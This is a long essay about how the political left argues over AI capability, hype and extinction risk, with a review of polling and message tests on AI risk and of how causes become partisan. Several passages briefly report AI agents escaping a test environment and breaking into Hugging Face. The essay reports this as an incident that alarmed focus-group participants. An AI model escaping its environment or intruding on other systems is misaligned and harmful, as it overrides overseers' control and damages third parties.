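In autumn 2025 the left-wing magazine N+1 predicted that the AI bubble would burst and that the technology's improvement, "already slowing with the release of GPT-5", would stall. This prediction combines a claim about investment with a claim about engineering.

The claim about investment has serious defenders. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble Not the Apocalypse* argues that the main threat to American jobs is a crash, because so much of the economy now depends on a bet on AI. Some companies that said they had replaced workers with AI later quietly rehired them or gave the work to gig workers. Jacobin's *Don’t Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI* (2025) treats hype as a permanent feature of an economy in which venture capitalists decide what gets built. The technology writer Cory Doctorow thinks executives mainly need to convince the market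 that their companies will keep growing, and that they move to a new bubble when the old one fails.

The claim about advertising has a name, "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". A critic who warns that a product is terrifyingly powerful is also telling investors that it is powerful. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna apply this to AI in their book *The AI Con* (2025), which calls artificial intelligence "a bill of goods you are being sold to line someone's pockets". They consider talk of extinction part of the con, and tell workers that AI won't replace their jobs but will make those jobs a lot worse.

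None of the four claims follows from another. A system that understands nothing could keep improving. Progress could stop tomorrow and the existing products might still earn back what they cost, or progress could continue while competition drove prices so low that investors lost their money. British investors lost fortunes on railways in the 1840s, but the trains kept running. *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs*, Wray's Jacobin article about the work of technology writer Nick Srnicek, makes a similar point. Even Jeff Bezos and Bill Gates have acknowledged a bubble, but Wray thinks a crisis is very unlikely to bring down the largest firms. Advertising is also sometimes true. A company that sells burglar alarms benefits from people's fear of burglars, even though burglary is a real risk.

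Some left-wing writers keep the claims separate. Katch, in *Capitalist Unrealism*, rejects the industry's hype but grants that language models have made breakthroughs in automating writing and coding. Brian Merchant, a journalist who writes about the history of automation, said in a Carnegie Endowment discussion that there was little controversy over whether AI could write code. Others confuse the claims. Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, complains that people he calls deniers start arguing that AI is a bubble once "it's just a silly parrot" stops working. His complaint is fair when people cite the bubble as evidence that the technology is weak, but many people believed from the start that AI was a bubble.

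### Reasons to distrust the industry

Some of this doubt comes from the technology industry's earlier false promises. Matt Bruenig, who founded the left-wing People's Policy Project and does not share the autocomplete view of AI, told Kagan-Kans that the industry had spent about a decade fixated on blockchain and cryptocurrencies, which he considers useless for production. Then Mark Zuckerberg renamed Facebook after the metaverse, a virtual world that few people wanted to visit. People who dismissed both lost nothing, and might reasonably expect to be right again about AI. But Kagan-Kans points out that AI has already done far more than either of those technologies. The earlier false promises are a reason to check claims about AI, which people can do by using it.

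Executives who warn of disaster and carry on building are harder to explain. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI at the University of Cambridge and has discussed the subject in left-leaning circles for years, says people new to it conclude that the executives are "complete psychopaths or they don't really believe that". Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. The joke works because everyone knows Ford could recall the trucks and the government could make it do so. AI companies face no comparable regulator. As in Gan's model of three racing companies, a firm that slows down alone removes only part of the danger and gives up much of its chance of winning. A third possibility is therefore that an executive is sincerely afraid and builds anyway.

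Ó hÉigeartaigh says the researchers who expect rapid progress have disproportionately moved from universities to companies, partly because their work needs a lot of computing power. Those who stayed are more skeptical on average, and people on the left tend to listen to academics and distrust corporate researchers. Academic publishing is also slow, so by the time a study of a language model passes peer review, companies may have released one or two newer generations. Kagan-Kans thinks the split has made the industry too optimistic and the universities too skeptical. He doesn't measure either effect, but the explanation is plausible, and it doesn't assume that people on the left were foolish, since they had good reason to trust academics.

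### The dispute of 2026

In his February 2026 essay, Kagan-Kans accused the left of deciding that AI was something "to hate, to mock, and to ignore", and so of leaving the subject to the right. The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and N+1 had all described language models as machines that predict words or rearrange old text. Doctorow had called AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". Kagan-Kans made exceptions for Bernie Sanders and some other politicians, who he thought were doing better than the intellectuals. Garrison Lovely had made the same complaint about the left in 2024, and the statistician Nate Silver had made it in early 2025.

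The essay compares the autocomplete argument with a familiar one about climate change, that carbon dioxide is too scarce to matter because it makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere. That argument overlooks how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation. The autocomplete argument similarly treats predicting the next word as too simple to matter. In both cases, Kagan-Kans argues, people wrongly assume that a mechanism that sounds minor must have minor effects.

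Gita Jackson, who describes herself as "a hard leftist and gadget lover", replied in Aftermath's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*. Jackson denied that repeating a simple calculation billions of times makes it any more substantial. But almost everything a computer does consists of simple steps, so their simplicity is little evidence of what the whole system can't do. She had a better case when she objected that Kagan-Kans gave no evidence that prediction forces a model to build some representation of the world, though such evidence exists. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and found that they could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. This is far from understanding a human being, but it is more than stitching sequences together haphazardly.

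Jackson also mentioned that AI often failed to count the Rs in "strawberry". Language models receive text in chunks of several letters, which made this question unusually hard for them, and newer models get it right. But her main argument was about exploitation, and it didn't depend on AI being weak. She had grown up expecting machines to give people more leisure, and then watched companies like Uber take over an industry and leave its workers worse off.

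Merchant's reply, *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, focused on the left's influence. He pointed to polls in which Americans were more worried than enthusiastic about AI, local campaigns that had stopped data centers, state laws, and public support for striking writers and actors. He gave left-liberal critics much of the credit, though he added that AI executives had helped by announcing their plans to automate the world's jobs. This is a good answer to the charge that the left has no influence, but it doesn't address the charge that many of its writers have misjudged the technology, since a movement can be popular and still be mistaken.

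Catherine Bracy of TechEquity, which leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups in California, mostly sided with the critics. She writes in *The Critics are Right* that dismissal of AI is widespread among the left's own policy experts and makes it impossible to offer people a convincing vision of the future. But she thinks it hardly matters politically whether AI that matches humans is close, because existing systems are already changing society. She is probably right about laws on automated management or surveillance, but the question matters a great deal for a ban on superintelligence, which would be unnecessary if superintelligence were impossible.

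The argument resumed in September, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that AI developers feared their work might wipe out humanity before 2030, and that this fear was "not a marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who stayed at the company, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. The British socialist writer Richard Seymour called the risk "100 percent bullshit" on X. Nathan Robinson, who publishes a left-wing American magazine, asked how AI was supposed to cause extinction.

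Seymour made a more careful case in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but argues that their fear still serves the business because it supports the argument that if careful people don't build the dangerous machine, careless ones will. In this way, "the risk is the justification" for building it. He also denies that a language model has goals of its own, any more than a thermostat does. He argues that researchers who speak of its goals are describing regularities in its output, then treating that description as a cause that can produce further goals such as self-preservation.

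That is a valid objection to some loose talk, but it proves less than Seymour wants. He accepts that treating a model as if it had goals predicts its behaviour well in situations researchers have tested. Denying that a chess computer wants to win doesn't help anyone beat it. Safety depends on how the behaviour carries over to untested situations, which only evidence can settle. The summer's incidents with AI agents changed some minds on the left, though Seymour attributed the most famous incident to tools the company had supplied and restrictions it had relaxed.

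The next day Leigh Phillips took the other side in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). Phillips grants that the criti-hype argument looks reasonable after cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and after decades of false alarms about overpopulation, the Y2K computer bug and a particle collider that might destroy the earth. But earlier false alarms don't prove that this one is false, just as a wolf did eventually come in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Phillips also lists people and institutions that warn about AI without owning any of it, including independent academics, the UK's AI Security Institute and Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England. Bailey's warning concerned the banking system, so it isn't evidence that AI could cause extinction, but it does show that fear of AI doesn't come only from the industry.

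Skeptics reply that journalists choose their experts badly. In the British magazine Prospect's article on the same episode, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Bender objects that news coverage treats people in the industry as authorities and ignores critics or labels them "sceptics". The article also acknowledges a difficulty for this view, which is that Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable".

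Jacobin published a range of views on AI. Nine days before Phillips's article, it ran *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), in which Lovely treats the risks as existential and calls for limits on the industry's power. A week after Phillips's article, it ran a piece by Branko Marcetic about the damage AI was already doing. The left is still arguing about these questions, so quoting any one of these articles as its view means taking a side.

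### The record of late 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which governs how prime numbers are distributed. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Eliezer Yudkowsky noted that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof around 2035.

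The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each logical step. Independent experts confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his knowledge of some of the mathematics. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, said that no human yet fully understood the proof. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* counts the hypothesis among hundreds of long-standing problems that people had solved with AI since September.

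The 2025 prediction that AI would stall has therefore failed, though AI could still reach a limit. N+1 made the prediction only weeks before Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released much stronger models, and progress has been even faster since.

Seymour's doubts about AI in mathematics have also held up poorly. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), an Italian summary of his article, reports his objections to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing liquids. He noted that OpenAI had built on results by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, and that no journal had reviewed the work. In November those two mathematicians announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's. Companies do exaggerate, but anyone with enough computing power can now run the checking programs, so skeptics in this field no longer have to rely on a company's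 reputation.

The Riemann proof is weaker evidence against Bender and Koller than it might appear, because more can be done with form alone in mathematics than in most subjects. A computer can verify a proof without understanding what a prime number is. Bender could accept the result and keep her definition of meaning. But many of her readers had concluded that a system without understanding could only imitate what it had read, and they now have to explain how such a system helped prove something nobody had proved in 167 years.

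Success in mathematics may not carry over to other tasks. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility of models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Developers can train a model very effectively when a program can mark its answers, which no program can do for a wedding plan. This is a much better argument for doubt than the parrot argument. But it is less reassuring about safety than about jobs, because a computer can largely check whether software works and whether an attacker has broken into a network. Yudkowsky argues that a computer can also largely check improvements to AI itself.

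There is also less rigorous, everyday evidence from outside mathematics. In *AI Is Too Consequential For Half-Baked Lefty Critiques*, Singal draws on his long experience as a writer to call Claude "a pretty good editor" that can read a 1,200-word draft in about four seconds. He adds that a beginner who relied on it to fix a column could end up with a disaster.

It is still unclear whether AI investment is a bubble, and the mathematics can't settle that. Anthropic held the largest initial share sale in history on 19 November, the day before Alpöge's announcement, and Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* describes financial markets as troubled afterwards. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't bring in the revenue needed to pay for data centers, so investors could lose a great deal of money even if the technology works.

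### Is the left more skeptical than everyone else?

The reply on LessWrong held that doubt was more common on the left than elsewhere. Kagan-Kans supports a similar claim with magazine articles, social media posts and conversations. One post describing ChatGPT as a machine that "autocompletes sentences" had more than 70,000 likes, which shows that the view is popular but not that it is more popular on the left. Writers for small magazines may also differ from the socialists and trade unionists who don't write for them.

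In one survey, 44% of Republican political consultants used AI for work every day, compared with 28% of Democratic ones. But some consultants may avoid AI because they object to it rather than because they doubt its abilities, and consultants are hardly typical of either party.

Polls suggest that Democrats, if anything, doubt AI's power less than Republicans do. In AP-NORC's September poll, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say that AI was developing too fast, which people who thought it had stopped developing would be unlikely to say. Harris voters were also more likely than Trump voters to see a serious risk that AI would destroy humanity. Most Democrats are not on the left in the sense used here, so these polls can't refute the claim about leftists, but they do suggest that doubt about AI's power is not what divides the two parties' voters.

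### Worries that survive if AI stays weak

Many of the left's complaints don't depend on who is right about capability. A boss can threaten to replace an illustrator with software that draws badly. Hayes introduced her interview with Merchant by asking what happens when a technology "doesn't have to work particularly well to remake the world". The biases that *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* describes come from the training text, and a weak model has them too. Data centers use water and electricity whether or not the models inside them can reason. If investors lose confidence, the buildings may stand empty, and people who never used AI could lose their jobs in the resulting recession.

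Some harms are worse when a system is weak and people believe it is strong. A lie detector that doesn't work, for example, can get an innocent person fired. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Marcetic argues that exaggerated claims have encouraged armies and hospitals to use AI before it is ready, and that people who don't know the technology are more likely to accept its mistakes. Progressives can therefore consistently call AI useless and warn that plutocrats will oppress the world with it, a combination that the conservative columnist Ross Douthat mocks in *The left need sharper AI politics*.

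The fears closest to AI safety depend on AI becoming very capable. If systems never get much better than people at most work, nobody will lose control of a superintelligence, and owners will still need workers who can strike. Hacking and fraud require a less capable AI, because a criminal needs a useful tool but not a superhuman one.

Left-wing critics can make an argument that holds however capable AI is by leaving capability out of it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, does this in *A Roadmap for Action*, which treats AI as a fight about "power, not progress". In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix goes further and argues that getting rid of all the hype would solve hardly any of the problems. Calling something hype is a technical claim, and a company can answer it by making the product work. If an insurer uses inaccurate software to reject sick people's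 claims, critics can embarrass it by publishing the errors, but once the software is accurate, their case will depend on having objected to something else.

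## Which messages about AI risk persuade the left, and how do others react to them?

When researchers test messages about AI, complaints about powerful companies appeal to Democrats and to many Republicans. Nobody has shown that such complaints make people more afraid of losing control of AI. The most promising way to raise that fear among both liberals and conservatives is to describe something an AI system has already done, though the evidence comes from focus groups. Like the polls, the tests don't separate the left from liberals.

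### What convinced liberals and conservatives

In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a message, which shows researchers which moments persuaded them or put them off. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* describes two rounds of these tests, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

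The researchers thought a speaker should begin with people's present worries about AI, use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risks, and then turn to regulation. In July they supported the part about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the researchers replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

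The August script began with jobs, data centers, harm to children, dehumanization and privacy. It then covered the break-in, followed by future dangers: people using AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, and AI threatening humans on its own. Engagious reports that this sequence worked with men and women of both ideologies.

The incident may not explain all of the improvement, because the researchers also changed other parts of the script. They replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanizing. The new claim did much better, especially with liberals. The researchers also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by mentioning *Terminator* and *2001*.

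The July result suggests that starting from grievances about companies may not persuade people that AI could be catastrophic. Conservatives already had present-day complaints about AI, and hearing them repeated did not make catastrophe believable. The result also fits the claim on LessWrong that AI executives had put off right-wingers, but Engagious didn't test leftists separately, so the result doesn't show whether executives had put them off too.

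In July, participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe:

- safety tests of AI systems by the Department of Energy
- compulsory reports of worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" for turning AI off in a crisis
- stronger export controls on chips
- freedom for states to pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centers

Conservatives accepted government regulation grudgingly, and preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that officials would enforce them incompetently. Advocates of these measures may therefore not need to convince anyone that AI could cause a catastrophe, though advocates of a ban on superintelligence, which was not among the six measures, probably do.

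Engagious gives no separate score for attacks on companies or billionaires, although the script introduced the policies with the claim that leading companies weren't taking safety seriously. It also doesn't name a sponsor or say how many people took part. The number of participants matters because focus groups are usually small. Even if liberals and conservatives in general liked a message equally, a gap as large as seven of ten liberals versus four of ten conservatives would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

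### Jobs, children and extinction

A larger test, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), produced a clear ranking of themes. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI risk. The team wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and in October 2025 asked 1,063 Americans which would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time, and typically saw each message about three times.

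Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, particularly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

Of the six themes, inequality is the closest to the corporate-power argument, so its low score is discouraging for the proposal. But the score doesn't test that argument directly, because messages about inequality need not blame a company and messages about other themes, such as jobs, can. The inequality messages got their strongest response from people aged 25 to 34.

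The method forces people to choose between messages, so it ranks them without measuring how persuasive each one is. A message about extinction could come last and still persuade people, if the other messages persuaded more of them. The test also doesn't show what happens when a speaker combines themes, as Engagious did.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers outside their experience. They admit that nobody has tested these explanations for AI specifically, but they draw a useful comparison with nuclear weapons. When the television film *The Day After* alarmed Americans in 1983, viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and some remembered the Second World War, so they didn't have to imagine a ruined city from nothing. The break-in at Hugging Face did far less harm, but it may have given Engagious's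 participants a similar starting point. It happened after this test, so a message about losing control might do better today.

Although jobs scored high, people in focus groups rarely saw a threat to their work as a political matter. They cared a great deal about their work but often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Trade unions exist partly to change that attitude, so they may be better placed than AI safety groups to turn this worry into political action.

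The foundation had earlier surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland, looking for groups that might campaign about AI. One group, called "World Guardians", is affluent and socially progressive, votes often and tends to mistrust AI developers. About 60% of them think there is too little regulation of AI. Another group, "Tech-Positive Urbanites", use AI keenly but fear for their own jobs. One member from Florida told a focus group that capitalism could not run "without the exploitation of free or cheap labor". Both groups include people who would probably welcome a message about corporate power, but the message test results do not show their reactions separately.

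Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger about everyday harms will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which would also help against catastrophic risks. They acknowledge that politicians might instead settle for parental controls or age limits on chatbots. They don't claim that people who worry about jobs or children will come to fear extinction.

### Complaints about companies

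Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats, has tested the left's complaint about corporations more directly. For *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), the firm asked more than 6,000 people to choose between pairs of opposing statements. The first row of the table is from December 2025, and the rest are from March 2026.

| Statement | Alternative | Harris voters choosing the statement | Swing voters | Trump voters |
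|---|---|---|---|---|
| America is rigged for the elite, and only big corporations and the wealthy can get ahead | America is mostly fair to people who work hard | 88% | 67% | 41% |
| Government should help workers who lose jobs to AI, even if this limits tech companies' profits | Government should help tech companies innovate and beat the world, even if they profit while eliminating jobs | 67% | 56% | 50% |
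| Tech companies should not make unlimited profits from AI, and should pay for the jobs it eliminates | Tech companies should profit as much as the free market allows | 64% | 55% | 46% |
| A tax on the companies that profit most from AI should pay for protecting workers | A tax on fortunes above $50 million should pay for it | 47% | 48% | 50% |

Harris and Trump voters were 47 points apart on whether the country is rigged, but only 17 or 18 points apart on the second and third pairs, which were about AI. On both, more Trump voters sided against the companies than with them. Many people who reject the left's general account of the economy seem willing to accept a version of it about AI. However, the statement about helping workers also promised new jobs and benefits such as health care, so some people may have chosen it even though they had nothing against the companies.

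ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a think tank partly funded by technology companies, calls the survey a Democratic messaging document. It objects that the questions force a choice between helping workers and enriching corporations, although new technology can raise living standards generally. That objection is a good reason not to treat the answers as the public's considered view of economic policy, but it matters less in a test of messages, because politicians use loaded language too.

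Blue Rose also combined experiments on more than 1,000 videos in the style of social media posts, measuring how much each one increased support for Democrats. Videos that applied economic populism to AI did better than those on other topics. In one script, the speaker says mega-corporations want to fire everyone and keep the profits, and promises a guaranteed job, free health care, protected housing and income protection of up to $250,000. "They work for the bots," the speaker says. "We work for you." The speaker also claims that AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure that ITIF says is far from the estimates in mainstream economic research.

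The videos are good evidence that populism about AI can help Democrats, but not that it makes viewers more concerned about uncontrollable AI, which the sample script doesn't mention. Viewers may have liked the promises more than the attack on corporations. A message that succeeds by helping one party could also put off supporters of the other.

Conservatives have their own version of the complaint about elites. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 people for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that opposes federal attempts to block state AI laws. They showed people statements by public figures without the names, so nobody could react to the speaker's party. About 44% of voters agreed with Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, that AI works against the working man and is "operating to install a rich and powerful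 elite". Fewer agreed with David Sacks about cutting red tape for AI companies (35%) or with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation (32%).

Pope Leo XIV's statement that builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment was the most popular, with 60% agreement, and it didn't blame anyone. Toscano and Stone don't break these results down by party, so their results don't show whether Democrats like Hawley's words as much as Republicans do. A union leader could have said much the same thing as Hawley, and it would be useful to know whether conservatives would still agree if they learned that the words were hers.

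Corporations aren't always the most effective opponent to name, even in economic messages. The Abundant Future's *Democrats Don’t Have to Choose Between Populism and Abundance* reports that voters blamed rising costs more on politicians "who'd rather fight than fix problems" than on corporations and billionaires.

Toscano and Stone also asked voters when companies should face major financial penalties. 69% supported penalties if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant, and 70% did if a chatbot convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide. People can therefore take a loss of control as seriously as harm to a child when the question describes a specific event, but they may support a penalty for an event without expecting it to happen.

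### When talk of power calms the fear of AI

The FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, has come closest to testing the corporate-power argument itself. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on research with 8,255 Americans, 7,867 of whom took part in three online experiments between July 2022 and March 2023. Researchers randomly assigned participants to read one of several short messages or none, then asked for their views on AI.

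One message in the third experiment came close to a pure statement of the left's case. It described a system "rigged to put profits over people", in which big corporations control most new technology and ignore the harm their AI can cause. FrameWorks Institute gives the message's full wording but not its result. Its graphs cover only findings that support its recommendations, so the omission may mean the message had little effect, but this is weak evidence. The experiment also recorded participants' parties, so the researchers may already have data on how Democrats and Republicans reacted.

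They do report results for a milder message about power. Some participants read that AI echoes society's biases, and others read that it echoes the interests of powerful people, who have a lot of control while "the rest of us have very little". Compared with people who read nothing, agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was 6.5% higher among those who read about power and 1.75% higher among those who read about society's biases. In interviews, messages about power led people to suggest remedies such as industry regulation. This was a useful change because the public tended to blame individuals who misused AI rather than companies or the market.

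FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (August 2026), a guide for campaigners, advises them to present AI as an issue of power and to say explicitly that control is concentrated in corporations.

The institute also recommends explaining AI in a way that makes people less afraid of it, which is a difficulty for AI safety. It advises campaigners to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data, and to add that AI isn't aware or conscious as humans are. Some interview participants had thought that AI could one day take over human societies, and this definition seemed to reassure them. Examples of injustice had a similar effect in focus groups. After discussing cases such as software that sends more police to Black neighborhoods because it learned from past arrests, participants talked less about AI as an existential threat and more about preventing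 harm.

FrameWorks considers this a success because it sees the fear of a takeover as a misconception that hides human responsibility for AI. An AI safety advocate would consider some of it false comfort, since a system can escape control without being conscious. An advocate who borrows this way of talking about power and bias could therefore win a left-wing audience's agreement while making that audience less worried about AI escaping human control.

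That risk is plausible but far from proven. The evidence of reassurance comes mostly from short interviews and from focus groups with 36 people, all of it gathered before the break-ins of 2026. Much of the reassurance also seems to come from the definition of AI rather than the criticism of powerful companies. An advocate could omit the definition, or say that companies control AI now but may lose control of it later. FrameWorks tested neither approach.

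### Direct warnings and the fear of distraction

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the AI ethics critics' claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. According to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which consistently concerned them more.

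This is good evidence against the idea that one fear simply replaces the other. Someone addressing the left can therefore mention extinction without making listeners care less about biased software or lost jobs. But reading a few headlines is different from following years of news coverage. The experiments also cannot show what happens in institutions, where money and officials' time are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, says that the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain open questions.

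Many people reject warnings about extinction because they have other priorities. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 36% of those who disagreed with the 2023 statement on extinction said other problems were more important, and climate change came up particularly often. In an earlier survey, 59% of the public had agreed with the statement and 26% had disagreed. An advocate can answer the objection about priorities by supporting action on both problems, but someone who thinks dangerous AI is impossible needs a different argument.

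Short, direct warnings seem to have some effect on people who haven't thought much about the subject. In a pilot experiment described on the Effective Altruism Forum, Noah Wilson gave people educational material about catastrophic risks, which they read for an average of three minutes. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because people who have just read alarming material can guess which answer the researcher wants.

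A direct warning may also become less persuasive once people hear counterarguments. AI Impacts, a research group, showed arguments about existential risk to roughly 570 people. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary, reports that when people also saw counterarguments, they lowered their estimate of the risk more often than they raised it. Without counterarguments, they were slightly more likely to raise it, and the average increase was 1.3%.

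### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that compares a corporate-power message about AI with a safety message and reports the results by party, although the proposal to frame AI safety for the left depends on that comparison. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about greedy AI companies, about a system that escapes its makers, about both or about neither, then ask them all how likely AI is to escape human control and what governments should do about it. To learn about the left, they would also have to recruit enough socialists and trade unionists to distinguish their answers from those of liberals.

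The existing tests can't be combined to fill this gap because they measured different things. Blue Rose measured support for Democrats, FrameWorks mostly measured beliefs about bias and about how AI works, and Trippenbach and colleagues measured which messages people thought would move them to act. A message about corporate greed could do well on all three measures without changing anyone's mind about whether a company can control its AI.

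Few of the tests include an opponent's reply. Engagious tested a script in favour of AI, and participants doubted its promises about health, food, the economy and patient tutoring for children. But on the left, advocates are more likely to hear that companies exaggerate the danger to sell their products. That reply appeals to the same distrust of companies as the corporate-power argument, so the message that wins a left-wing audience's attention could also make the reply more convincing.

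A study on another subject shows how researchers could include such a reply. In *Kitchen Table Populism Wins*, from the Center for Working Class Politics, 6,100 Americans read a Republican message about immigration or government waste, then rated messages from a pool of 13 Democratic ones. Economic populist messages beat the Republican message among persuadable voters in nearly every case, and the best one won more approval than disapproval even among Republicans. None of the messages was about superintelligence, but researchers could test AI warnings the same way, by having people read a skeptic's argument before they rate a warning.

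Even a message that still persuades people after they hear a reply may not affect how they vote. Toscano and Stone randomly varied the party and AI policy of imaginary candidates, and found that both Trump and Harris voters favoured candidates who would make companies liable for harming children. They warn that people's predictions about their own votes deserve some skepticism. An imaginary candidate with a single policy also makes AI seem more important than it would in a real campaign. AI came 29th in Blue Rose's ranking of 39 issues by importance, although it had risen more than any other over the previous year.

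## What are the risks of making AI safety a left-wing cause?

If the left adopts AI safety and the right doesn't, many conservatives may reject it because of who supports it. Something like this happened to climate change in the United States, and the commenter on LessWrong feared a repeat. The fear is reasonable, since political scientists have studied several ways a cause becomes partisan. But by late 2026 voters had not split over AI as they have over the climate, and AI safety advocates probably have less control over the outcome than the people warning them assume.

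### How a cause becomes partisan

People often follow their party without noticing. In 2003 the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked liberal and conservative students to judge a welfare proposal that was either very generous or very strict. When nobody mentioned parties, liberals preferred the generous version and conservatives the strict one. When Cohen told them which party backed the proposal, they sided with their own party, even if it backed the version they would otherwise have disliked. Most denied that this had influenced them. Party positions matter less to people who know what a policy contains. John Bullock found in 2011 that people who read a detailed description of a health care policy gave its content at least as much weight as the parties' positions, but few voters will read a detailed description of an AI licensing bill.

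People may also deny a problem because they dislike its usual remedy. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay named this tendency "solution aversion" in 2014. They showed people a forecast of rising temperatures together with a proposed response. Among Republicans, 22% accepted the forecast when the response was government regulation, and 55% accepted it when the response relied on the free market. In another experiment, supporters of gun control played down the number of violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. Each experiment had fewer than 200 participants, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Still, a conservative who first hears about uncontrollable AI from someone proposing public ownership of AI companies has a similar reason to doubt the danger.

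An AI safety group that wants help from unions and environmentalists may have to back their positions on wages and power plants in return. Kathleen Bawn and colleagues argued in 2012 that American parties are alliances of activists and interest groups that support one another's demands.

Making AI safety a left-wing cause could lose it Republican support, as happened with the Green New Deal, a plan to fight climate change and create jobs. In December 2018, when most Americans had never heard of the plan, researchers at Yale and George Mason universities described it to voters without naming its backers, and nearly two-thirds of Republicans supported it. Two months later Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a version that also promised guaranteed jobs and health care, and Fox News covered it heavily. By April fewer than half of Republicans were in favour. Voters learned of the plan's Democratic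 backing and its extra promises at about the same time, so the surveys can't show which reduced Republican support more.

Extra demands can also attract supporters. Parrish Bergquist, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes found in 2020 that Americans were more likely to support a climate plan if it came with affordable housing or a $15 minimum wage. A broad programme might therefore gain more total support but be harder for Republican politicians to vote for.

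When a cause is identified with one party, the other has a reason to defeat it, since any success would help its rivals at the next election. Frances Lee studied Senate votes from 1981 to 2004 and found that senators divided by party more often on proposals the president had championed. The effect was strongest on subjects that had little to do with left-right ideology, such as space exploration. AI safety was once such a subject, so President Biden's executive order on AI may have given Republicans a new reason to oppose the cause.

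The fate of a partisan cause also depends on who holds office. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed federal domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003, and found that a program was more likely to lose funding or disappear as the party balance in Congress moved away from what it had been when the program was created. A cause can also lose supporters when its party wins. Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas surveyed more than 5,000 antiwar demonstrators and found that Democrats largely stopped coming after Barack Obama's election, although the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan continued. Many had apparently been protesting against a Republican president as much as against the wars.

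### How Americans split over the climate

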